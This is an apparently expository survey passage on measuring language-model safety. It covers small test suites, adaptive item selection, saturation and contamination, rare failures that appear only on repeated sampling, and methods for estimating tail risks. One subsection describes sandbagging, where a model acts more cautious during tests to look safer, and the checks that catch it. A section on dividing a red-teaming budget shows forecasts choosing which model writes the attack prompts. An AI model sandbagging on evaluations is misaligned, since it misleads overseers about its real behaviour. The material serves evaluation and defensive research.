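Before building fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues drop items whose results hardly vary. With at most 82 models, their threshold removes only items on which all the models received the same label. An item that every model passes is useless for ranking them, and it has no stable difficulty estimate because lowering the estimate always improves the fit slightly. Li and colleagues use a stricter rule on their benchmarks, dropping items with a mean accuracy above 95%. With 77 models, that would remove an item that three of them fail.

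Yet the items that every model passes may include the ones that matter most. Suppose that all 82 models refuse a request for help with a biological weapon, and that a new model answers it in detail. The fixed subset no longer contains the item. An adaptive test that kept it would hardly ever choose it, because at an expected pass rate of 99.9%, even an item with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of only 0.004. On the full benchmark, this failure would lower the model's score by less than 0.02 percentage points, but anyone who looked at the results for that category would see it. With the short test, the tester never sees the failure, and the rankings may still agree perfectly.

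Even when a short test includes such an item, the scoring does not reflect how bad the failure is. Spagliardi and colleagues convert every result to safe or unsafe, so on AIR-Bench an evasive answer counts the same as detailed instructions. The two-parameter formula then weights each item by its discrimination, so when two models take the same items, their estimated abilities depend only on the total discrimination of the items each one passes. A catastrophic failure on an item that discriminates poorly therefore lowers a model's estimated ability less than a minor failure on one that discriminates well.

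Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that they discard severity, and they suggest statistical models for graded scores. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores, but it still aims to rank models. Graded scores would record how severe a failure was if the test included the item that exposed it, but the selection rule would still favour items on which models differ.

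A tester who wants to rank models using few items without missing grave failures could run a set of mandatory items alongside the adaptive ones, regardless of how much the mandatory items inform the ranking. One prompt from each AIR-Bench category would take 314 items, 94% fewer than the full benchmark. This would catch a model that fails most prompts in a category, but probably not one that fails a single prompt out of 18, or one whose failures appear only on repeated sampling.

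## Small, diverse test suites

A suite of a few dozen to a few hundred test cases is small enough to run every day and for one person to read in full. Developers use such suites to screen new models quickly, to check that each change hasn't broken anything, and to keep a readable record of known failures. They can write the cases by hand to cover a list of harms, select them statistically from a larger benchmark, or add a case each time the model fails. Whichever method they use, the suite is a static benchmark until someone changes its cases.

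### One hundred blunt requests

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 English prompts that nearly every model should refuse. The prompts cover five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Each area has ten questions and ten instructions. One researcher drafted the prompts, the others revised them over several rounds, and at least three people checked each final version.

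The team ran 15 models of the time on every prompt, once with no system prompt and once with one that stressed safety. Three trained people labelled all 3,000 responses and agreed unanimously on 92%. Without a system prompt, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B gave no unsafe responses, while Mistral 7B gave 49 and Dolly v2 gave 69. The safety prompt lowered the average share of unsafe responses from 25% to 16%, though Dolly v2 got slightly worse. A suite this short also lets people check which prompts a model failed. Falcon 40B failed only one prompt out of 100, but that prompt was about child abuse.

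The suite now distinguishes poorly between leading models. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists November 2025 scores from Stanford's safety leaderboard, where a score of 1 is the safest. HarmBench is a larger collection of harmful requests.

| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
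| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are two points apart on the small suite and 51 points apart on HarmBench. The *SimpleSafetyTests* entry in Stanford AIMS's benchmark database lists results for 81 models and marks the suite as saturated. With scores this close, one or two disputed labels can change the order. The best automatic judge that Vidgen and colleagues tried in 2023 agreed with people on 89% of responses. Its 11% error rate is larger than the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.

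The suite can still screen out an unsafe model. A model that complies with such plain requests will probably comply with subtler ones, so there is little point in running tests that take more work before fixing it. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a score with no unsafe responses means only that the suite found no risks, not that the model is safe.

A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) exposes this with 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

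### What a score out of 100 can measure

Suppose a developer draws 100 cases at random from last month's customer requests, each independent of the others, and the model passes 95. The standard error of the pass rate is

√(0.95 × 0.05/100) ≈ 0.022

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 4.3 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from 90.7% to 99.3%.

This formula understates the uncertainty in small suites. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If the model passes every case, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval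 is 88.8% to 97.8% for 95 passes in 100, and 96.3% to 100% for 100 passes.

A hand-picked suite has no such margin. Vidgen and colleagues did not draw their prompts from a defined population, so there is no wider pass rate for the score to estimate. A score of 95 means that the model passed 95 of these prompts. Running the suite again would show how much the score varies between runs, but not how the model would respond to prompts outside it. Adding "plus or minus four points" to the score would wrongly suggest that it also applies to those prompts.

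### Twenty-five items from thousands

A suite selected from a larger benchmark can be used to estimate results on the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with eight safety benchmarks, containing 5,255 items, and results from up to 192 models. Using the logistic model from adaptive exams, they built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three abilities they had identified: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The three tests have 75 items in total, less than 2% of the original number.

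They selected the items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. The random subsets had the same number of items from each benchmark and received the same statistical correction, so the differences in the table come from the choice of items.

| Ability | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
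|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selection reduced the error by 24% for refusal strictness but by only 3% for contextual harm, where a random subset would have done almost as well.

An adaptive test can be shorter still if the aim is to reproduce the results of a single benchmark. On HarmBench and two others, about ten adaptively chosen items ranked models nearly as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and cut the amount of testing by 97% to 99%. With 25 items, the advantage of adaptive over random items in estimating the score shrank to between 4% and 21%. For an average over all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive items were as accurate as about 55 random ones, but beyond 100 items the two methods were practically equal, so adaptive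 selection is most useful for very short tests.

Scores in a varied suite can also partly cancel out when averaged, as with HarmBench, which rewards refusals, and OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took a plain average of these two and a third refusal benchmark, and 25 adaptive items reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured strictness in the same direction. They recommend reporting different abilities separately.

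### Checking whether the model is putting on an act

Sandbagging usually means deliberately underperforming on a test. On a safety test, the worry is that a model will refuse more than it does in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. The person-fit check that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried missed most models instructed to be cautious throughout the test.

Comparing the result of a 40-item test with an earlier estimate of the model's ability fills much of this gap. Caution throughout the test raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. Checking for large changes flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and combining this check with person-fit caught 94% to 97% of runs across the three kinds of sandbagging tested. Using both checks must produce at least as many false alarms as the 10% that person-fit allows alone.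 The comparison also fails if the model was already sandbagging when the tester made the earlier estimate. The researchers warn that a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

Saved responses can also reveal when a model's behaviour has changed but its name has not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one such online model two months apart and found that the pass-or-fail results differed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark, when ordinary variation would have accounted for about 2%. A developer who relies on someone else's model can detect such changes by regularly rerunning a small suite. It helps to compare individual items as well as totals, since new failures and new passes can cancel out.

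### Adding each new failure

Developers who already have users can draw test cases from real failures, such as those in bug reports and support requests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks of this kind. It argues that this is enough early on because changes to a new system tend to have large effects.

If we treat the tasks as a random sample, a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 80% on 50 tasks is more than three standard errors, so a small suite can detect it. A rise from 90% to 94% is less than one standard error, so a mature system needs a larger or harder suite.

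Tasks that the system still struggles with show whether it is improving. Anthropic suggests that once the system passes these tasks reliably, the team should move them to a regression suite and run it continuously. The suite's pass rate should be nearly 100%, so a clear drop means that something has broken. The topic trees in AdaTest can also be used for regression testing.

In a suite this small, a single faulty task can distort the score. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and it advises writing a reference solution to prove that the task is possible. If a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is probably broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grading marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this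 and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

Recorded failures can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model fails each of 50 inputs 20% of the time, and each input was added to the suite because the model failed it once. On the next run, the same model will pass about 40 of them. If a developer has edited the model's instructions in the meantime, the edit will seem to have worked. The developer can avoid this mistake by running the suite again with the old instructions as well as the new ones.

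*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* describes a tool that helps developers grow a test suite as they write a chatbot's instructions. A language model suggests inputs that the current instructions may handle badly. When the developer marks a response as wrong, the tool prompts for a reason and generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies beyond that case. It then proposes a change to the instructions and runs the new version on every case collected so far. In one example, a bank's chatbot refuses a question about credit scores because the question also mentions job applications. The developer might mark this wrong because the bot should answer questions about credit scores in any context.

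Sixteen university students wrote rules for moderating online comments, using both the full tool and a plain version without generated cases or suggestions. They had up to ten minutes with each. Their test suites averaged 14.2 cases with the full tool and 7.9 with the plain version. They marked 51.9% of the cases as failures at some point with the full tool, compared with 26.7% with the plain version. The students then labelled 20 real comments that were not in their suites. The instructions written with the full tool matched these labels better, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed violations and false alarms) of 0.69, compared with 0.56.

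The study does not show how much of this improvement came from the growing suite, because the full tool also suggested better instructions. The share of failures was higher partly because the tool tends to generate cases similar to known failures. The suites were almost 80% larger but covered only 18% more categories under the researchers' classification. Growing a suite from failures works well for finding problems similar to known ones, but finding problems that nobody has met requires another source of cases.

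### Keeping the cases different

The simplest way to diversify a suite is to spread it across categories. SimpleSafetyTests has an equal number of prompts for each harm area and type of request, so gaps are easy to see. But spreading the same number of items over more subjects makes each subject's result less precise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one pooled test for all eight benchmarks instead of a separate test for truthfulness, the rank correlation for one truthfulness benchmark fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

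Including cases that call for opposite behaviors adds another kind of variety. While testing web search, Anthropic found that improving only on cases where the model should search could produce a model that searches for almost everything, so it added questions that the model should answer from memory.

Sorting test cases by difficulty helps a suite stay useful as the model improves. Practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* described dividing cases into easy, medium and hard. Failures on easy cases show that something basic has broken, while hard cases show where the instructions are unclear. The study similarly used 20 comments, 12 clear and eight borderline.

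A developer with a large collection of failures can use a program to group them by similarity and choose a few from each group. Suppose 240 of 300 recorded failures are variations on one trick and the remaining 60 fall into 14 other groups. A random sample of 30 would contain about 24 versions of that trick, while two cases from each group would cover all 15 kinds. The pass rate on the grouped sample would not reflect how common each kind is unless the developer weighted the results.

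Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two cases test the same weakness. *RACC* (2026) instead measures coverage by identifying safety-related patterns of activity inside the target model, then measuring how well a suite of attacks activates them. In controlled tests, adding invalid or redundant prompts did not inflate the coverage score. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

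### How a suite wears out

A test suite loses value when developers train on its cases, but it can also lose value without anyone deliberately doing so. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this to repeatedly using the same validation set. Developers keep the changes that raise the score, so they gradually select methods that suit those questions. Small public suites are especially vulnerable because a developer can patch every failure individually.

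*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard, a model that filters harmful messages, classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. The paper suggests leaked test data as a possible cause. Another filter, Granite Guardian, had a gap of only about 6.5 points. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are the most likely to appear word for word in training data, so the hard, unpublished ones provide most of the useful information.

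Benchmarks also saturate as models get better. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference could be chance, although a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the factors together. Sometimes a suite tests the wrong thing for newer models. Anthropic describes a code review company that was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 until the company replaced its single-step coding tests, which had missed the model's gains on longer tasks.

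OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports scores of 0.99 to 1.00 for four models on the company's standard test for disallowed content. The next year, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5* system card that the test no longer gave a useful signal and that it planned to stop publishing the results. It introduced a harder set drawn from real conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), that set consists of cases that existing models did not yet handle well, so its error rates do not represent ordinary use. Anthropic also added harder tests of its safeguards in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

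### Replacing cases without losing the thread

New cases keep a suite difficult, but the resulting scores can't be compared directly with old ones. OpenAI warns readers not to compare results from different system cards directly, and it reruns earlier models on the current tests for comparison. A team with a small suite can also get a comparison by running both the old and new cases on at least one round of models. It can keep the retired cases as a regression suite.

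Choosing test cases that older models failed biases the comparison in favour of the new model, as in Adversarial NLI. One of OpenAI's tests for factual errors consists of conversations in which users flagged mistakes by earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on that set. But the reduction was about the same on conversations chosen to represent factual questions in general, so the choice of cases probably does not explain most of the improvement.

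Held-back cases can show whether developers have fitted the model to the suite. Suppose a team splits 100 cases at random, gives 50 to the developers and hides the rest. Months later, the model fails one of the visible cases and eight of the hidden ones. If the developers had gained no advantage on the visible half, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. This calculation works even for hand-written cases, because the split was random. *Measuring what Matters* recommends holding back some items for this reason, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest rotating hidden subsets. Rotation matters because developers learn something each time they see results from the hidden half. Hiding cases does not prevent saturation, though, since a better model will pass them too.

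Reading the responses can keep a test suite useful a little longer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts of correctly solved items still contain information about a model's capability. The same may be true of safety tests. For example, Vidgen and colleagues counted both a bare refusal and a reply that offered support as safe, although the second may be much more useful to a person in danger.

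Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that items selected from a larger benchmark may not remain informative for future models, so the full benchmark still needs to be run occasionally. A team could run the short test after every change and the full benchmark before each major release, then select new items if the results begin to disagree. The full benchmark also includes the items that every earlier model passed, which the short test leaves out.

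## Failures that appear only on repeated sampling

A pass on a benchmark usually means the model gave one acceptable response to the prompt, and the next response may be different. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks each token. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and compliant answers over five runs at a temperature of 1.0. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, yet 5% to 12% of prompts still gave mixed results. Part of this is probably due to rounding differences in the hardware, and part is due to inconsistent judging. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also found that failures become rarer at low temperatures but do not disappear.

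If a prompt has a failure probability of *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* runs is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Failure probability | No failure in 5 runs | No failure in 150 runs | No failure in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 86% | almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 98.5% | 37% |

### Hidden failures in AIR-Bench

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failing prompts a short test misses. They ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times each on two small models at a low temperature of 0.2, then ran every prompt another 150 times as a separate test. A hidden failure is a prompt that passed all of the first five runs and failed at least one of the 150.

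| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that failed, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Responses that failed, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures | 790 | 214 |

The overall failure rate hardly moved, but the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. The overall rate is an average over prompts, and extra runs only make it more precise. Prompts with high failure rates dominate it. In the five-run test, Qwen's 771 failing prompts produced about 2,135 failures, so on average they failed in more than half of their runs. A prompt that fails once in fifty runs adds little to the average, but the model will still sometimes help with that request.

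Even 150 runs miss some of these failures. Seven Qwen prompts and eight Gemma prompts failed in the five-run test and then passed all 150 runs of the second test.

### Choosing which prompts to run again

Qwen had passed 4,923 prompts, and running each of them another 150 times takes about 740,000 queries. Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict from the five-run results which of these prompts would fail later. Their predictor, a collection of decision trees, received an embedding of each prompt and 35 simple features of its text, such as length and readability. They trained it on four fifths of the prompts and used it to score the remaining fifth, rotating until every prompt had been scored. They kept prompts with the same intent in the same fifth, so the predictor could not succeed just by recognising a rewording of a prompt from its training data.

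The highest-scoring 10% of apparently safe prompts contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures (201 of 790) and 18.7% of Gemma's (40 of 214). A random 10% of these prompts would contain about 10% of the failures.

Most of this gain doesn't require a trained predictor. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five nearest known failures found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as chance, compared with 2.54 times for the predictor. Ranking them by the share of failures among their 20 nearest neighbours found 2.31 times as many. For Gemma, the figures in the same order were 1.68, 1.87 and 1.82. Similar prompts tend to fail together, even when some of them have not failed yet, and adaptive testing relies on this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in school maths questions generated from templates, where a small set of inputs causes a disproportionate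 share of the wrong answers.

The comparison with chance leaves out a simpler option, which is to run every prompt 15 more times instead of running a tenth of them 150 times. Both take the same number of runs. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 15 runs. If the hidden failures were typically that common, 15 more runs of every prompt would find about a quarter of them, as many as the predictor did. Broadwater and Broadwater compared only different ways of choosing prompts for 150 runs each. A tester might find more failures with fewer runs on a larger share of the high-scoring prompts, because each extra run of the same prompt is less likely to reveal something new.

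The results also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. On a sample of 200 responses, it agreed with one of the researchers 80.0% of the time, and that researcher considered about 19% of the responses it flagged as failures to be acceptable. Judging errors matter more as runs accumulate, because one flagged response out of 150 is enough to mark a prompt as failing. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 at random, about 14% of prompts that never produce a failure would appear to have a hidden one. The measured share of prompts with hidden failures was 16% for Qwen but only 3.8% for Gemma, which suggests that random errors are rarer than one in 1,000. But if the judge is consistently wrong about certain kinds of prompt, those errors would look like hidden failures, and the predictor would learn to find them, as in Bayesian red teaming.

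### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small models and drew 10,000 responses to each request at a temperature of 1.0. When each model gave only its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. Over 10,000 responses, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 17.9%.

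The number of responses can also change which model looks safer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% as Llama at first but reached only 63.9%. These totals are even more sensitive to judge errors than the AIR-Bench totals, since a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 responses would flag 63% of requests.

Few testers can sample 10,000 responses to every prompt, and even that is far short of the scale of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to preview a new model's behaviour by running it in realistic conversation contexts before release. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such direct measurement becomes imprecise when failures are rare. Testers then have to extrapolate from what they can measure, or sample in a way that makes rare failures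 appear more often.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt in a deployment

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a small sample to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest failure probability among a much larger set of prompts from the same source.

1. Measure the failure probability *p* of each prompt in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
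3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out what share of the sample scores at least that high, and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as one prompt in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It shows that the far tails of many distributions have the same shape, which is approximately a line for these scores.

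For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt fails with probability 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 prompt with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the one-in-10,000 prompt fails with probability 10⁻² and the one-in-100,000 prompt with probability 10⁻¹. A deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include a prompt that fails about one time in ten, although no prompt in the sample fails more than once in 10,000 attempts.

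Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands. Many of those misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

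In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

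A deployment can also be risky when no single prompt is. The chance of at least one failure over *n* queries, with one response each, is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If 100,000 prompts are each sampled once, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this probability. When they started from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

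### Dividing a red-teaming budget

The same forecasts can help a red-teamer decide which model should write the attacks. Jones and colleagues considered choosing between Claude 3.5 Haiku and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed that Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The red-teamer tries between 100 and 1,000 prompts from each model, forecasts the highest failure probability each would reach with the full budget, and spends the rest of the budget on the model with the higher forecast.

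In one case, Sonnet's prompts were more effective and improved faster as their number grew, but the forecast correctly predicted that ten times as many prompts from Haiku would be the better choice. Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts' accuracy was 79%. The method is most useful when a wrong choice would matter most, but it adds little when the two options are close.

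### When the forecasts can fail

The forecast relies on ten prompts, so an unusual sample can make it inaccurate. It also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as the sample. Attackers change their prompts when they learn what works, and Jones and colleagues did not test the forecast under those conditions. Their largest deployments were only about 1,000 times the sample size, because they needed to check the forecasts against real measurements.

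*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that safety training does not necessarily make the worst case easier to forecast. If training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, and a forecast that was too low before may still be too low. To address this, the paper makes predictability part of the training. It splits the training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment.

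Rewording a request can also change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail when people ask for the same thing in other words.

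Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than forecasting for new requests, because a random split puts versions of nearly every original request in both groups.

### Sampling from a less cautious copy

Estimating a failure probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues reduced this with importance sampling. They alter the target's internal activity to make a copy that refuses less often, sample responses from the copy, and weight each response by

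probability under the target / probability under the copy

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses divided by the total number of responses. Active testing similarly uses weights to correct for how it chose prompts from a pool, but here the weights apply to different responses to a single prompt.

Suppose the target responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the copy once in five. If all the harmful responses have the same weight, that weight is the ratio of the two rates, 1/2,000. A sample of 500 responses from the copy would contain about 100 harmful ones, giving an estimate of (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the target would contain no harmful responses 95% of the time.

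In practice the weights vary, because each one is a product over all the tokens in a response. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the ratio reaches about 17,000, and one such response can outweigh all the others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the copy has to fail often enough to be useful but stay close enough to the target to keep the weights stable. To balance the two, Angell and colleagues mix the copy's predictions with the target's, and use the copy to generate only the beginning of a response and the target to generate the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

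Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but the method requires access to the model's weights. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a related method from statistical physics that repeatedly rewrites the end of a response and keeps or rejects each change. They used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something hard to read.

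### Splitting promising responses

Splitting makes rare failures appear more often in a sample without changing the model. The program pauses partway through generating a batch of responses, copies those that seem to be heading for a failure, and drops some of the others. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted a version of this method from molecular simulation.

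1. Start *N* responses, each with a weight of 1/*N*.
2. Let the target model extend each response by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial responses into groups according to how likely they seem to end in a failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places, and fill them by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among its places.
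5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete.
6. Add up the weights of the responses that failed.

Suppose there are eight partial responses, each with a weight of 1/8, and only one looks risky. With two groups of four places each, the program makes four copies of the risky response, each with a weight of 1/32. It reduces the other seven responses to four, each with a weight of 7/32. If two of the four copies go on to fail and nothing else does, the estimate is 2/32, or 1/16. Plain sampling would have completed the risky response only once, giving an estimate of either 1/8 or zero.

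The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, because copying and dropping never change a group's total weight. But the grouping affects how much the estimate varies. Early in a response, the judge has little text to score, so Liu, Didier and colleagues first group partial responses by the target's internal activity and switch to the judge's score later.

They tested several groupings on one prompt for a small story-writing model, which produces a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. Plain sampling would have needed 2.16 and 2.02 times as many responses to match the precision of the two best groupings. It would have needed only 0.38 times as many to match grouping by the score alone, and 0.18 times as many to match random groups, so both were worse than plain sampling.

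Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates, 2.0 in 100,000, was larger than the probability being estimated. That probability is also uncertain, because it comes from about a million plain responses, which would contain only about 13 failures. The spread of the estimates suggests that the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues did worse than plain sampling on this prompt, so its large savings elsewhere do not extend to every model and failure.

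Liu, Didier and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 responses per estimate and five repetitions. The last two columns show the spread of the Weighted Ensemble estimates and the standard error expected from plain sampling at the same budget.

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 plain responses | Importance sampling | Weighted Ensemble | Spread, Weighted Ensemble | Expected spread, plain sampling |
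|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Weighted Ensemble came closer than importance sampling on all three. It seems to have improved on plain sampling only for the rarest failure, and five repetitions give only a rough idea of the spread. When failures occur a few times in a hundred, a tester may as well use plain sampling.

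Splitting has another advantage if researchers later broaden the definition of a failure. On the story-writing model, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the old samples. Importance sampling then underestimated the new probability by 58%, because its altered model produced mainly the most toxic text and little of the milder kind. The Weighted Ensemble runs that used internal activity were off by about 1% to 2%.

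Splitting can also search over prompts. Eshra and colleagues raise the threshold for a bad response in steps. At each step, they keep the prompts whose responses exceed the threshold and make variations on them. If one in ten prompts passes at each of five steps, the probability of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but each step only has to measure a one-in-ten chance. The method needs only the target's responses, so they could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far they have applied it to overlong and repetitive answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution of token sequences, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

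### Scoring the estimates

Ordinary measures of error work badly for very small probabilities. If the true value is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², so a method that always estimates zero appears very accurate. Measuring error on a logarithmic scale has the opposite problem, because any estimate of zero then has infinite error.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that avoids both problems. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *e*, it is

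∫ (*t* − *q*)/(*t* + ε)^α d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *e*

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how the penalty for guessing too low compares with the penalty for guessing too high. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high. With α = 2, the low estimate's penalty is 4.8 times the high estimate's. When combining results for several events, Parulekar and Liu weight the penalties so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare events.

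Parulekar and Liu used it to compare methods for estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. They tested small models with one to four layers, on tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, so it returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which applies splitting to the internal activity, gave estimates that were closer on average but varied more.

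The ranking depended on α. With equal penalties, the splitting method came first on two of the three models and tied on the other. With α = 2, the method that overestimates came first because it rarely made the more heavily penalized error of underestimating. A developer who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that method, but one who has to investigate every alarm might not.

Calculating the penalty requires the true probability. Parulekar and Liu knew it only because earlier researchers had run more than four billion random inputs through these tiny models for each of the eight input distributions, which nobody can do for a frontier model. Testers can check a method on failures common enough to count, but the Llama results show that its advantage can change greatly between failure rates of 3% and 0.25%.

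## What a found failure and a clean result each prove

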